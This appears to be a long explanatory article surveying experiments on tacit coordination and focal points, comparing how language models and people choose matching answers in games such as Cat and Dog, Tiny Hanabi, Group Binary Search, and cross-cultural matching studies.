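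Models coordinated worse when Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was an identical copy, even though this gave them a better reason to use the light, since a model and its copy should default to the same way of using it. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent, and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall only about half the time, down from more than 95 percent. Being told that their partner was a copy made these models more confident, but they had no usable default code for signaling with the light.

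### Does more reasoning help?

Some smaller models made more of these mistakes when they reasoned for longer. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.2 points at low reasoning effort and 0.9 at high effort. According to Hayler and colleagues, the extra reasoning made such models more likely to imagine a convention and assume that their partner shared it. Newer and larger models improved with more reasoning, though by very different amounts. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model removed the wall.

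| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 13 | 74 |
| Grok 4.5 | 26 | 46 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 | 11 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and more capable than GPT-5.2, but it removed the wall far less often. These figures cover only Alice's first move, not the final scores. A model that never removes the wall could still do well with its own copies if it used the light consistently, as Gemini 3 Pro did, but it couldn't count on an unknown partner to share its way of using the light.

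In a later round of games, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 each played Alice and Bob in every possible pairing. They averaged 3.3 points, still short of the 5 that Alice could have guaranteed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, so it evidently removed the wall each time, which its predecessor had not done. With only five games per pairing, the other scores are too noisy to rank the models. A short written warning against arbitrary conventions raised every pairing's score to 5.

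### Programs written in advance

Hayler and colleagues also tested code agents, which are language models that write a complete program for playing the game before it starts. (Text agents, by contrast, choose each move as it comes.) The instructions warned that programs from other models might be on the other side, and that coordination often fails because of incompatible conventions. These are the average scores in Cat and Dog:

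| Author of the program | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

In the first column, each program plays almost perfectly with itself because its Alice and its Bob use the same convention, whatever it is, so a developer who ran only this test would wrongly think the problem was solved. The second column rests on only three pairs of programs per model, so the exact numbers mean little, but Claude Opus 4.5 clearly did not write the same convention every time. Scores in the last column are close to what Bob would get by guessing at random.

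Many programs matched the words to the bulb's states by putting each pair in order. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant "cat". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so an unlit bulb meant "cat". Strict alphabetical order would also put "off" first. All the models tried to apply an objective rule, but there were too many such rules for them to coordinate reliably.

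### When labels supply a convention

The same kind of reasoning worked very well in another of the games, Tiny Hanabi. Each of two players has a card, 1 or 2, that the other can't see. The first player plays A, B or C, and the second sees this and replies. If both play B, they get 8 points whatever their cards are. They can get 10 if the first player uses A and C to reveal their card. In the version with symmetrical payoffs, it doesn't matter which letter stands for which card.

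This game is structured much like Cat and Dog, with a safe option and two equally good conventions. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5 points out of 10, compared with −0.5 in Cat and Dog. The models could all recognize that A goes with 1 and C with 2, but Cat and Dog has no comparable association between a light bulb and a cat. Conventional algorithms for zero-shot coordination ignore what labels mean, so they choose the safe option here and score 8, less than the language models' programs.

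The original version of Tiny Hanabi has different payoffs, and only the reverse convention, with A for card 2 and C for card 1, guarantees 10 points. Programs written by different models averaged 6.5 points in this version, which is worse than always playing B. GPT-5.2 worked out the best convention from the payoffs, while Claude Opus 4.5 used A for card 1 and B for card 2 and called this natural. Associating A with card 1 had helped the models coordinate in the other version, but here it conflicted with the payoffs.

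I think these games explain most of the pattern so far.

Models trained on similar text have similar associations, so they are likely to give the same first answer, such as Paris, the number 1, or A for card 1. When the associations are weak or conflicting, a model can still produce a plausible reason for almost any choice. To do well, it has to predict whether its partner would produce the same reason, and accept a certain loss if it would not.

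Hayler and colleagues give a similar explanation. They think that models fail to recognise when no shared convention exists and reason poorly about how a partner will read a signal, though their experiments can't separate the two. They also noticed that models were very reluctant to give up 5 points to remove the wall, so some failures may come from a dislike of guaranteed losses. Changing the signals' labels gave mixed evidence. When the signals were a red light and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often, perhaps because neither colour suggested an animal. But Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often, which this explanation does not predict.

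A third game puts the two kinds of cue in conflict. Both players choose a lever and are paid only if they choose the same one. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than any other, and a big red arrow points at a different lever. If the lever with the arrow pays 1, a player should choose it whenever the partner is more than about 50.2 percent likely to do so, because the extra hundredth is worth almost nothing compared with a match. Neither choice is a mistake in itself. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs, and the other models alternated. Hayler and colleagues did not test people on this game, and people might well have split too.

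Text agents did best in Hint–Guess, where the clues resemble ordinary conversation. A hinter and a guesser each hold cards marked with a number and a letter, and both can see all the cards. Only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one card from their own hand, and the guesser must pick the target. The hinter can sometimes show a card identical or similar to the target, but some deals require a subtler inference. For example, the guesser might hold 1A and 2B, and the hinter 1A and 3C. If the hinter shows 3C, which resembles neither of the guesser's cards, the guesser can infer that the target is 2B, because a hinter who meant 1A would have shown 1A.

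Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast played one another in deals of this kind. They gave the same hint as a person would in every game that called for an identical card, a similar card or an inference by exclusion. In deals that combined similarity with exclusion, they did so 94 percent of the time and won 92 percent of the games. Overall, text agents used the same strategies as people in an earlier study and matched their scores, which averaged 0.75 out of 1.

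The language models' rare failures were less human. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a 1C to indicate a 1C. Grok 4.1 Fast ignored the match and sorted both hands. It noted that the 1C was second in Claude's hand, so it picked the second card in its own. Code agents routinely made this kind of mistake and did poorly at the game. A sorting rule can be logical and still fail, because the partner has no reason to think of it.

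Even a real human convention can make coordination fail if only one partner relies on it. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. Experienced players often assume that any card a partner hints at will be worth playing. In a simplified version, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that covered one useful card and one useless duplicate. GPT-5.2 assumed that both were useful, played the duplicate and ended the game with a score of zero.

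### Repeated rounds

Partners who play together repeatedly can learn a convention that they could not have guessed. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a ten-round version of Cat and Dog that replaced the animals with coloured levers and the signals with shapes. Revealing the answer every time would earn 50 points, and perfect signalling would earn 100. Text agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 when paired with copies of themselves, although the same model had scored about −1 in the single-round game. GPT-5.2 averaged 83.

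Programs by different models averaged only 25. Three of the models used schemes that were reasonable but incompatible with one another. Grok 4.1 Fast matched squares to blue because both came first in the instructions, while Gemini 3 Pro matched circles to blue because both came first in the alphabet. DeepSeek V3.2 used a square for "same lever as last time" and a circle for "changed".

Learning is harder in a larger group, where nobody can see what any particular partner did. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies this with a game called Group Binary Search. Each member of a group submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns either the direction of the error ("too low") or its exact size ("too low by 25"). A game lasts at most 15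 rounds. The paper compares groups of models with human groups from a 2011 experiment, using the same targets and group sizes. The table gives the average number of rounds when models reasoned step by step, counting unsolved games as 15.

| Players and feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3, exact error | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
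| 2–3, direction only | 9.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| 4–7, exact error | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| 4–7, direction only | 10.8 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| 10–17, exact error | 11.1 | 12.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 14.8 |
| 10–17, direction only | 12.9 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 14.6 | 14.1 |

These are old models, and the results are less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. In the smallest groups, all four models beat people when players knew only the direction of the error. But the models lacked people's ability to benefit from better information. When they knew the exact error, people solved the game faster at every group size, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 consistently took longer.

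When players are told the exact size of the group's error, each is tempted to correct all of it at once. If three players' total is 30 too low and each adds 30, the total becomes 60 too high. They would reach the target if each added 10, or if one added 30 and the others changed nothing. Maini and colleagues found that human groups corrected about 77 percent of an error on average, which brought them closer to the target without reaching it. Groups of models corrected about 139 percent, so they tended to overshoot and then swing back.

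People also settled into different roles. In the largest groups, 19 percent of players kept the same number throughout a game with exact feedback, so the others had fewer changes to adjust to. No model did this, and many changed their number every round. Human groups also got faster over successive games, by about 0.6 rounds per game with exact feedback and 0.9 with direction only, while most groups of models showed no clear improvement.

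In Group Binary Search, mixing different models in one group made their behaviour more varied but did not help. With exact feedback, mixed groups took 13.8 rounds on average at the smallest size and never solved the game at the larger sizes. Two different models did much better than two copies of the same model when the task was to name different things, because any difference between partners was useful there. In Group Binary Search, the differences have to fit together, so that some players hold still while others adjust.

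The researchers then trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to keep its number more often. It almost never did so at first but nearly always did by the end of training. Groups generally solved the most games at intermediate stages of training, when some players changed their numbers and others kept theirs.

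## Do language models choose what people choose?

Language models tend to choose what people choose when a question has one very popular answer, such as "rose" for a flower. When several options in a list could each stand out, models often choose a different one than people do, and a person paired with a model may do little better than chance. Most of the evidence about lists comes from Aharon and colleagues, who gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

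### Scores on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Each city had its own set of 14 multiple-choice questions. Players earned points for any answer under "pick", for a correct prediction under "guess" and for a match under "coordinate".

The main analysis covers seven freely downloadable models whose full written reasoning is visible: three 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen of about the same size, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. Aharon and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but did not mix those models' answers with human ones. The table gives normalised agreement within each group, where 1 is the level expected by chance.

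| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People hardly agreed when they chose freely, and trying to match raised their score by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. The models agreed much more when choosing freely, and trying to match raised their score by only 0.15 to 0.29. In Amsterdam, people scored much higher when coordinating than when guessing, which fits team reasoning, while in Nottingham the two scores were close. The models did not reproduce this difference between the cities. The Llama models had a clear gap between guessing and coordinating on both sets of questions, and the Qwen models had almost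 none on either.

These scores treat all the Llama models as one group and both Qwen models as another. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, people clearly outperformed the pool in Nottingham, both when guessing and when trying to match. A pool can score lower than the families in it because the families may have different favourites. Suppose that one family chooses A nine times in ten and B otherwise, while another family does the reverse. Two runs from the same family agree 82 percent of the time, but two runs from different families agree only 18 percent of the time, so a pool with equal numbers of each agrees 50 percent of the time. For someone who doesn't know which model they will meet, the pool is the better guide. (Aharon and colleagues write that people beat the single families in Nottingham too, but their own averages put the Llama models slightly ahead when guessing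 and well ahead when trying to match.)

The families could have scored this high without any shared sense of what stands out. A model that always picked the first option would score about 2.3 in this experiment, and several scores in the table are close to that. To find out whether models share people's focal points, we have to look at which options they chose.

### Where people and models part

Some of the largest gaps between models and people came from three Nottingham questions. One offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, both when guessing and when trying to match, while the models mostly split between two answers. Nearly all the models chose Saturday night when instructed to think like someone from Nottingham, so they had evidently learned what people think of it but didn't use this knowledge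 unprompted.

Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match scored 2.88, which implies that between 70 and 75 percent of them chose the favourite, Florida. Aharon and colleagues attribute this to its fame as a holiday destination. The models almost always chose whichever option was listed first. When the researchers told them to choose the option most different from the others, the models switched to Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 2.86, almost exactly the human score but on a different answer. Since at least 70 percent of people chose Florida, a model run that chose Ontario would match at most 30 percent of them.

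People matched easily when choosing from a list of things to win: champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy. Their score of 4.33 when trying to match means that about 93 percent chose money. The models most often chose chocolate, for no obvious reason. No more than 7 percent of people can have chosen it, about a third of the 20 percent expected from random choice. The models even agreed with each other slightly less when trying to match (2.71) than when choosing freely (2.80). When told to choose the most different option, they favoured winning nothing. It is the only option without a prize, but probably not one that many people would choose when trying to match.

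When choosing among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, the models often picked 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. People trying to guess each other's choices favoured 2000, the more obvious odd one out. The year 1981 was also popular with people, especially when they chose freely. Aharon and colleagues suggest that local events in Nottingham made it memorable, but if the participants were students around the turn of the century, some may have picked the year they were born.

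Being the only prime is as objective as being the smallest positive number, but most people would never check for it. Like the wavy grain on Bacharach's wooden block, it helps a player coordinate only if the partner notices it too. The models that chose 1979 seem not to have accounted for this.

### First options, central options and longer reasoning

To look for a pattern behind these choices, Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the options by the four structural cues, then compared people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. In Amsterdam, people relied more on extremeness when picking and guessing, but moved towards the uniqueness complement when trying to match, as they did with Mannheim. GPT-oss-120B spread its choices fairly evenly over the cues, but used uniqueness less. In Nottingham, people used every cue except the uniqueness complement, while the model concentrated on centrality.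 The researchers think this explains much of the models' weakness there.

This analysis depends heavily on GPT-5.2's judgement. It is easy to say which of five years is in the middle, but much less clear what makes one of five prizes central. An option can also belong to several groups at once.

The preference for first options is easier to establish, and it also appears in other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests that present AI safety risks as games. In one game, the model had to match another player on Alpha or Beta, and it called Alpha the natural focal point because Alpha came first in the alphabet and in the description. Many people might reasonably make the same choice. In some older models, the preference probably involved no strategy. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) left out several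 small models, including versions of Falcon and Llama 2, because they chose the first option more than 95 percent of the time, whatever it was.

Earlier research had suggested that people coordinate better when they think harder, so Aharon and colleagues tested whether this was true of models. They ran GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning did not raise agreement, and sometimes lowered it. GPT-oss-120B often produced increasingly elaborate arguments, then abandoned them and chose the first option on the shuffled list. Ballestero and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models matched one another about as well as non-reasoning models did.

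Both results concern agreement among models. Longer reasoning could move a model's choices closer to or further from human choices without changing how often the model agrees with itself. The GPT-oss models are also weaker than current ones, and newer models benefited from more reasoning in the Cat and Dog game.

### How often would a person and GPT-oss-120B match?

The closest evidence comes from Aharon and colleagues, who combined answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. Under the plain "coordinate" instruction, normalised agreement was lower in the combined sample than among people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

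The rule for pooled answers converts these figures into human–model agreement. In Amsterdam, people alone scored 1.85, so the combined sample scored 1.85 − 0.54 = 1.31. The calculation also needs the model's agreement with itself. That can't be lower than 1, because spreading answers evenly over the options gives 1 and any unevenness raises the score. Using 1 therefore gives the highest possible value for human–model agreement:

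2 × 1.31 − ½ (1.85 + 1) = 1.20

In Nottingham, the combined sample also scored 1.31, and the same steps give

2 × 1.31 − ½ (2.18 + 1) = 1.03

With five options, a person would match GPT-oss-120B at most 24 percent of the time in Amsterdam and 21 percent in Nottingham. Random choice would match 20 percent of the time. People matched one another 37 percent of the time in Amsterdam and 44 percent in Nottingham.

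The table applies the same calculation to all three instructions.

| | People alone | People and GPT-oss-120B combined | Human–model agreement, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 1.31 | 1.03 |

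The real values are probably lower, since few models spread their answers evenly. If GPT-oss-120B had a self-agreement score of 2, roughly the same as the Llama and Qwen models, the human–model agreement score when trying to match would be 0.70 in Amsterdam and 0.53 in Nottingham. A person would then match the model 14 percent of the time in Amsterdam and 11 percent in Nottingham, less often than they would match a partner who chose at random. This can happen when a model reliably chooses options that people avoid, as with chocolate.

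Aharon and colleagues do not report the last column, which is calculated from published averages. The calculation assumes that people and the model contributed equally to the combined sample, that every question had the same number of options, and that the people in the sample agreed as often as the full group did. With 50 answers to each of 14 questions, chance alone could move the results by roughly 0.2 either way. That could explain the difference between 1.20 and 1.03, but not the gap between either result and the human scores.

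### Open questions give a better result

Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 models to name things such as a flower or a city, which allows a similar comparison. They did not report agreement between people and models, but they published the five most common answers from people and from all the models combined, which are enough to estimate it. The table shows the results, in percent, for eight of the 12 questions when both groups were trying to match.

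| Question | People's favourite | Models' favourite | Two people agree | A person and a model agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Rose (84) | Rose (94) | 71 | 79 |
| Colour | Blue (60) | Blue (82) | 44 | 54 |
| Food | Pizza (43) | Pizza (75) | 20 | 34 |
| Letter | A (73) | E (50) | 54 | 37 |
| City | New York (50) | Paris (53) | 30 | 26 |
| Car maker | Ford (47) | Toyota (98) | 29 | 23 |
| Month | November (36) | January (51) | 22 | 16 |
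| Disease | Cancer (51) | Influenza (33) | 28 | 12 |

When both try to match, a person and a model would agree about 30 percent of the time over all 12 questions, almost as often as two people (31 percent). Both rates are roughly double those in free choice, which are about 15 and 14 percent. The true figures for people and models are probably slightly higher, because the calculation leaves out rarer answers.

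The models shared people's favourite answer on only four of the twelve questions (the fourth was a character trait, honesty), but they matched people often enough on those to make up for the other eight in that average. A partner that always gave the human favourite would have matched people 49 percent of the time. The models were consistent enough to come close to that rate if they had favoured the same answers as people.

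Some of the models' misses are easy to understand. The people were all in the United States and took part in November, which is presumably why so many chose that month, much as an earlier group had chosen 1990. A model that receives only the question has no particular reason to think of November. The misses on numbers are harder to explain. The models mostly chose 1, the textbook answer, but only 22 percent of people did, while 33 percent chose 2. Models may have learned more about how people coordinated in famous experiments than about how people coordinate now.

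These models did much better than GPT-oss-120B did on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. The comparison isn't clean because different models took part, but the type of question may also explain the gap. Open questions have no first option to fall back on, and some have a hugely popular answer. Bardsley and colleagues wrote their lists to test rival theories of focal points, so an option that won on one cue could easily lose on another. Real decisions probably include both easy and hard cases, and a model's record on questions with popular answers, such as roses and pizza, is a poor guide to how it would handle the harder ones.

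### The wrong partner

One objection to the comparison with GPT-oss-120B is that the plain instructions told it to match another LLM rather than a person. Choosing the first option may have been sensible with that partner, since the model had no indication that the researchers were shuffling the list.

The evidence partly supports the objection. Under the "culture" instruction, which described a human partner from the same city, adding GPT-oss-120B to the human sample lowered agreement by only 0.09 in Amsterdam but by 0.49 in Nottingham, which is still a substantial gap. However, this instruction also differed in ways other than the partner it described.

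Human–model agreement in Nottingham was at most 0.92 even under "pick", where there was no partner. This suggests that having a machine partner wasn't the only reason GPT-oss-120B chose differently from people. The evidence is weak, though, because people's own tastes varied so much that nobody could have matched them often.

On open questions, Ballestero and colleagues also told their models that the partner was another LLM, yet these models matched people about as often as people matched one another. Expecting a machine partner therefore doesn't by itself lead a model away from human answers, though it may have more effect when a list offers an easy machine-like rule. A proper test would give models the Nottingham lists with only the word "LLM" changed to "person" and compare their answers with the human ones.

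In one experiment by Aharon and colleagues, the model had no partner. They gave it 65 real cases of missing hikers and asked it to predict the point on a map where searchers had found each one. Telling the model to consider how lost people move and which features might attract them reduced the average error by only 11 metres across all cases. The average error fell more, from 2,580 to 2,410 metres, in the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 classified the hiker as having ended up near a salient feature, such as a trail junction or a shoreline. But GPT-5.5 made that classification using the hiker's location, which a search party would not have. The task also tests prediction rather than tacit coordination, since a lost hiker may not be trying to go where searchers will look.

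### When people know they are playing a model

All the comparisons so far use answers that people and models gave separately. In a live game, people can also change their choice because their partner is a machine. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) included a matching game in an online experiment with 2,905 people (*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*). Each player named one of five planets (Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars or Saturn) and earned 5 units for a match or 2 otherwise. ChatGPT made some of the choices for participants, who received the earnings.

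People chose the most popular planet 69 percent of the time when a person was choosing for the other side, but 60 percent of the time when ChatGPT was. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, identifies that planet as Earth. It also estimates that this shift would reduce earnings by 8.7 percent if people made the same choices with one another. When people didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was choosing for the other side, they chose much as they did when it was a person.

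The participants were right to doubt that ChatGPT would choose Earth, because it rarely did. It had the same instructions as they did, plus a request to pretend to be a person, so a machine partner can't fully explain its unusual choices. But this was ChatGPT in January 2023, and a current model might well choose Earth. A model that always did would match the 60 percent of people who still chose Earth with a machine partner. By comparison, two people who each chose Earth 69 percent of the time would match only about half the time.

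Another group of 647 people saw pairs of choices, one from a person and one from ChatGPT, and tried to tell which was which. In the planet game, they did worse than chance. Perhaps they expected a machine to give the obvious answer and a person to be more imaginative, but the reverse was true.

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, looked more closely at what people expect. In their game, three players each chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average won £3. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so a player who expects the others to realise this should choose lower still. Repeating the argument leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium, but most people stop well before that. Seventy-two students played against one another and then against ChatGPT and Claude.

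The students' average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4 to 15 percent. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six expected the models to work out the equilibrium, four expected them to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, and one expected them to cooperate at least with each other. Some of the drop in the average may have come from practice, because everyone played against people first. When the researchers left out the session that began with this game against people, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

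The students overestimated their opponents, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both chose 50. Claude's response described this as a reasonable guess at two-thirds of the average. The mistake didn't hurt the students, because any number below 50 would have won. It would do more harm in a matching game, where a person who expects the model to be strictly logical and a model that is imitating popular taste could each abandon the answer they would otherwise both have chosen. Current models reason far better than these did, so people's expectations may now be more accurate, at least about logic.

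Repeated play lets each side correct its expectations. Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4 in a game where both players gain by matching but each prefers a different option. People often solve such games by taking turns. GPT-4 usually chose its own preferred option, even against a simple program that alternated, although it could predict the program's next move from the fifth round. When the researchers made GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it matched people more often and those people earned more. They were also more likely to think they were playing against a person. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a newer live experiment, paired people with GPT-5.2 but used the prisoner's dilemma, where the difficulty is getting both sides to cooperate rather than choosing between equally good ways to match.

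## Do focal points differ between cultures, and whose do models share?

Different options sometimes stand out to people in different countries, and in two experiments people matched their compatriots' choices more often than foreigners' choices. Knowing that a partner lives abroad can change what people choose, but it doesn't necessarily help them match. It is less clear whose focal points language models share. In the experiments that asked people and models the same questions, the people came from the United States, Nottingham and Amsterdam, and the models did not consistently resemble any of these groups.

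### Words that one country uses more

A word may stand out more to people who meet it more often. Sontuoso and Bhatia (2021) tested this idea in *A notion of prominence for games with natural-language labels*, using word counts from Google's collection of digitised books. They gave 91 US residents lists of three countries or three food ingredients and paid both members of a pair 10 pence whenever they chose the same word. Players tended to choose the more frequent words.

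That could have been a reflex, so the researchers gave 160 other people a set of lists with different instructions. The least frequent word on a list got 6 percent of choices from people trying to match, 13 percent from people choosing freely, and 30 percent from people trying to avoid a partner who wanted to match them. The most frequent word got 46 percent from people trying to match and 48 percent from people choosing freely. Trying to match therefore mostly steered people away from obscure words. People trying to match succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice.

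To compare countries, Sontuoso and Bhatia recruited 40 US residents and 40 UK residents and wrote ten lists of words whose usage differs between American and British English, such as "paprika, curry, chili" and "oatmeal, porridge, granola". They ranked the words by comparing each word's share of its list's occurrences in American books with its share in British books. By this measure, chili is the most American word on its list and curry the most British. The measure favours distinctive words, which need not be common. For example, the most British word on the list of berries is "gooseberry".

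On word lists that the researchers wrote to bring out national differences, US residents chose the most American word 47 percent of the time and the most British word 23 percent of the time. UK residents chose the American word less often, 39 percent of the time, but still slightly more often than the British word, which they chose 35 percent of the time. Some UK residents knew that their partner was in the US, which may have influenced their choices.

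Sontuoso and Bhatia then simulated pairs from the recorded choices. The table gives the percentage that would have matched.

| Pair | Players knew their partner's country | Players did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Two US residents | 55 | 47 |
| Two UK residents | 43 | 39 |
| One from each country | 37 | 38 |

Pairs from the same country matched more often than mixed pairs, though UK residents who knew nothing about their partner matched each other barely more often than they matched Americans. The samples are small, and the 55 and 43 percent figures together come from only 23 people.

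### When both partners adjust

Players who knew their partner lived in their own country chose that country's most distinctive word 50 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for players who knew nothing about their partner. Players with a foreign partner chose their own country's word only 31 percent of the time and their partner's word 41 percent. They seem to have favoured their partner's vocabulary, but there were only 20 of them and a statistical test could not rule out random choice.

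Leaning towards the partner's focal point didn't raise the match rate, perhaps because players must then also coordinate on whose focal point to use. Suppose an American and a Briton choose between "chili" and "curry", and each picks their own country's word 90 percent of the time. They match only when exactly one of them departs from habit, or 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the time. If the American adjusts and picks "curry" 90 percent of the time, they match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time. But if the Briton adjusts as well, the rate falls back to 18 percent, even though each knows the other's focal point. Sontuoso and Bhatia made it harder to settle whose focal point to use by telling players that their partner "may or may not know where you reside".

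### Expecting foreigners to play like compatriots

Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, ran a much larger online experiment with more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. Players could prefer different matches, so this was not a pure coordination game. According to *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a news release about the experiment, each player chose one of three outcomes: 30 cents each, 50 cents for themselves and 20 for their partner, or the reverse. If the two players' choices differed, both got nothing.

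The equal split is the obvious candidate for a focal point, but the unequal outcomes pay more in total, 70 cents rather than 60. If a player expects the partner to choose the equal split with probability *e* and hold out for 50 cents with probability *u*, choosing the equal split earns 30*e* cents on average, while accepting the smaller share earns 20*u*. Accepting the smaller share is therefore better if the partner is more than one and a half times as likely to hold out as to split equally. A player who cares only about money could sensibly accept it in a population where people often hold out, but would lose money by doing so elsewhere.

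Most players chose the equal split, but players in India chose unequal outcomes significantly more often than players in the United States, sometimes taking the smaller share themselves. Players matched more often, earned more, and predicted their partners' choices better when those partners came from their own population. Each group expected the other to play as it did, so Indian players expected Americans to choose unequal outcomes. Jackson describes this as both groups projecting their own culture onto the other.

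This seems to conflict with the word games, where players with a foreign partner leaned away from their own country's words. Players may know more about another country's words than about how its people divide money. Many British people know from films and shops which foods Americans talk about, but few people have had much chance to learn how strangers in another country divide 70 cents. Mistakes caused by projection are also hard to detect in a single round, because a player who fails to match their partner does not learn why.

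Culture can also affect what happens after players fail to coordinate. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* describes a repeated game with 122 high- and low-caste men in ten villages in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Earlier experiments with American students had suggested that pairs who keep playing will almost surely settle on the outcome that is best for both. The village results suggest that groups differ in whether they take a loss caused by their partner as an insult. Because one outcome was best for both players, the game doesn't test salience, but the results suggest that repeated play may not help all groups recover equally well from early failures.

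### The same rules, followed more or less consistently

Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman (2020), in *Collectivism-individualism*, looked for cultural differences using a more abstract task than those involving words or fairness. They showed 93 students at Ariel University in Israel and 95 at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences a board with circles and squares, and asked them to assign every circle to a square in the same way as an unseen partner. Everyone knew that the other participants attended their own university, and the researchers never paired Israeli students with Chinese ones.

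Three rules can guide a player on such a board: assign each circle to the nearest square, keep clusters of circles together, and give each side the same number of circles. In both countries, most students fell into a group that matched well and put either nearness or equal numbers first. About 15 percent in each country followed no clear rule. The Israeli sample also contained two groups, together 23 percent of its students, that followed the same rules less consistently.

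The Chinese students matched more often on seven of the ten boards that everyone played, although the difference on one of the seven was not statistically significant. But the average match rate over the ten boards was 52 percent in both countries. Mizrahi and colleagues still conclude that the Chinese students were better coordinators, and they connect this with China's more collectivist culture.

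Much of the discrepancy comes from one board that was fully symmetrical, so none of the three rules applied. Chinese students matched 49 percent of the time on it, about the rate expected by chance, while Israelis matched 74 percent of the time. If there were two possible answers, about 85 percent of the Israelis must have given the same one. Mizrahi and colleagues point to earlier evidence that Israelis favour the right-hand side of symmetrical arrangements, which could be because Hebrew is written from right to left. This habit would not help an Israeli match a Chinese partner, who would be about equally likely to choose either side.

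The participants came from one university in each country, so the results may not hold for whole countries. But they suggest that people in different places can share the main rules and differ in how firmly they follow them, or in what they do when the rules don't settle the choice.

In *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination*, Abitbol (2009) put versions of Schelling's questions to a much more mixed group of 199 people from 45 countries. He recruited them from the online community of TED, which publishes recorded talks, and didn't pay them. The table compares their most popular answers with Schelling's results, in percent.

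| Question | Answer | Schelling | Abitbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | Heads | 86 | 69 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | 50/50 | 88 | 83 |
| Amount of money | $1 million | 29 | 26 |
| Four-by-four grid | Upper left | 59 | 18 |
| Time to meet | Noon | nearly all | 30 |
| Place to meet on a map | Bridge | 88 | 25 |

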